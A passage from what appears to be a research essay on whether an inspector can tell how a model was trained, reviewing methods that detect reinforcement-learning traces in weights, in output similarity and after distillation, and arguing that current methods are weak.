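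Other patterns are no easier to use. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the changes in two models trained by reinforcement learning pointed in almost unrelated directions, so there may be no common direction to search for. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) claims that the changes have a characteristic shape, with one dominant component followed by many that shrink at a steady rate. An inspector would need the weights from before and after the reinforcement learning to check for this shape, and B's developer never had A's weights.

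#### Signs in the outputs

Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers more alike, especially on the problems it was trained on. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) use this to test whether a model was trained on a particular problem. They sample 32 answers to the problem. For each answer, they count the edits needed to turn it into the most similar other answer, and divide that count by the answer's length. They then average the 10 smallest results. A low average suggests that the problem was used in training.

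Given one practised and one unpractised problem, the method scored the practised one as more suspicious 70% of the time across eight models, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful evidence across hundreds of problems but weak evidence about any single one. The choice of problems may also explain part of the effect. For the four publicly released models, the practised problems came from the training data, while many of the others came from hard competitions, where answers might vary more anyway.

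Zhang and colleagues also tested a model distilled from R1. Their method distinguished the problems used in the distillation from other problems 76% of the time. They conclude that the narrowing caused by reinforcement learning had partly passed to the distilled model. This result comes closest to showing that a trace of the reward can survive in another model's weights.

I don't think the result shows much. The student had trained directly on R1's answers to those problems, and supervised tuning can make a model's answers more alike even with no reinforcement learning in its history. A simple measure of how predictable the text was to the student scored 70% on the same task, so ordinary memorisation could explain much of the result. To isolate the effect of reward, researchers would need a second student, trained on the same problems with answers from a teacher that had never been through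 reinforcement learning.

Other methods for finding practised problems are at an early stage. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) introduced what it describes as the first benchmark for the task. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) found that tests based on probability have little to detect, because the reward doesn't require the model to reproduce a reference answer. *LaRA* (2026) looks for traces in the model's internal activations instead. All these methods start from a list of problems that the model might have practised, but an inspector may not know which repairs A attempted.

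None of this work identifies a sign of long-horizon outcome reward that reliably survives distillation into another model. Most of it covers single answers in mathematics, code and logic, so there could be a sign specific to 200-step tasks that no one has looked for.

### Finding the parent is not enough

Even if the tests worked perfectly and showed that B had learned from A and that C had started from A's weights, the inspector still wouldn't know how A was trained. If A's owner gave her both A and P, she might find that 80% of the weights matched. That would fit outcome reward over 200 steps, but it would also fit rewards for single answers, preference training, or a round of supervised tuning on A's own work.

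The link between QwQ-32B and R1 seems more informative because DeepSeek published a paper on how it trained R1. QwQ-32B's behaviour could at most point the inspector to R1. She would learn about the reward from the paper, including that it mostly judged single answers. If A's owner has published nothing, she would need A's training records or code to find out that the tests ran only after step 200.
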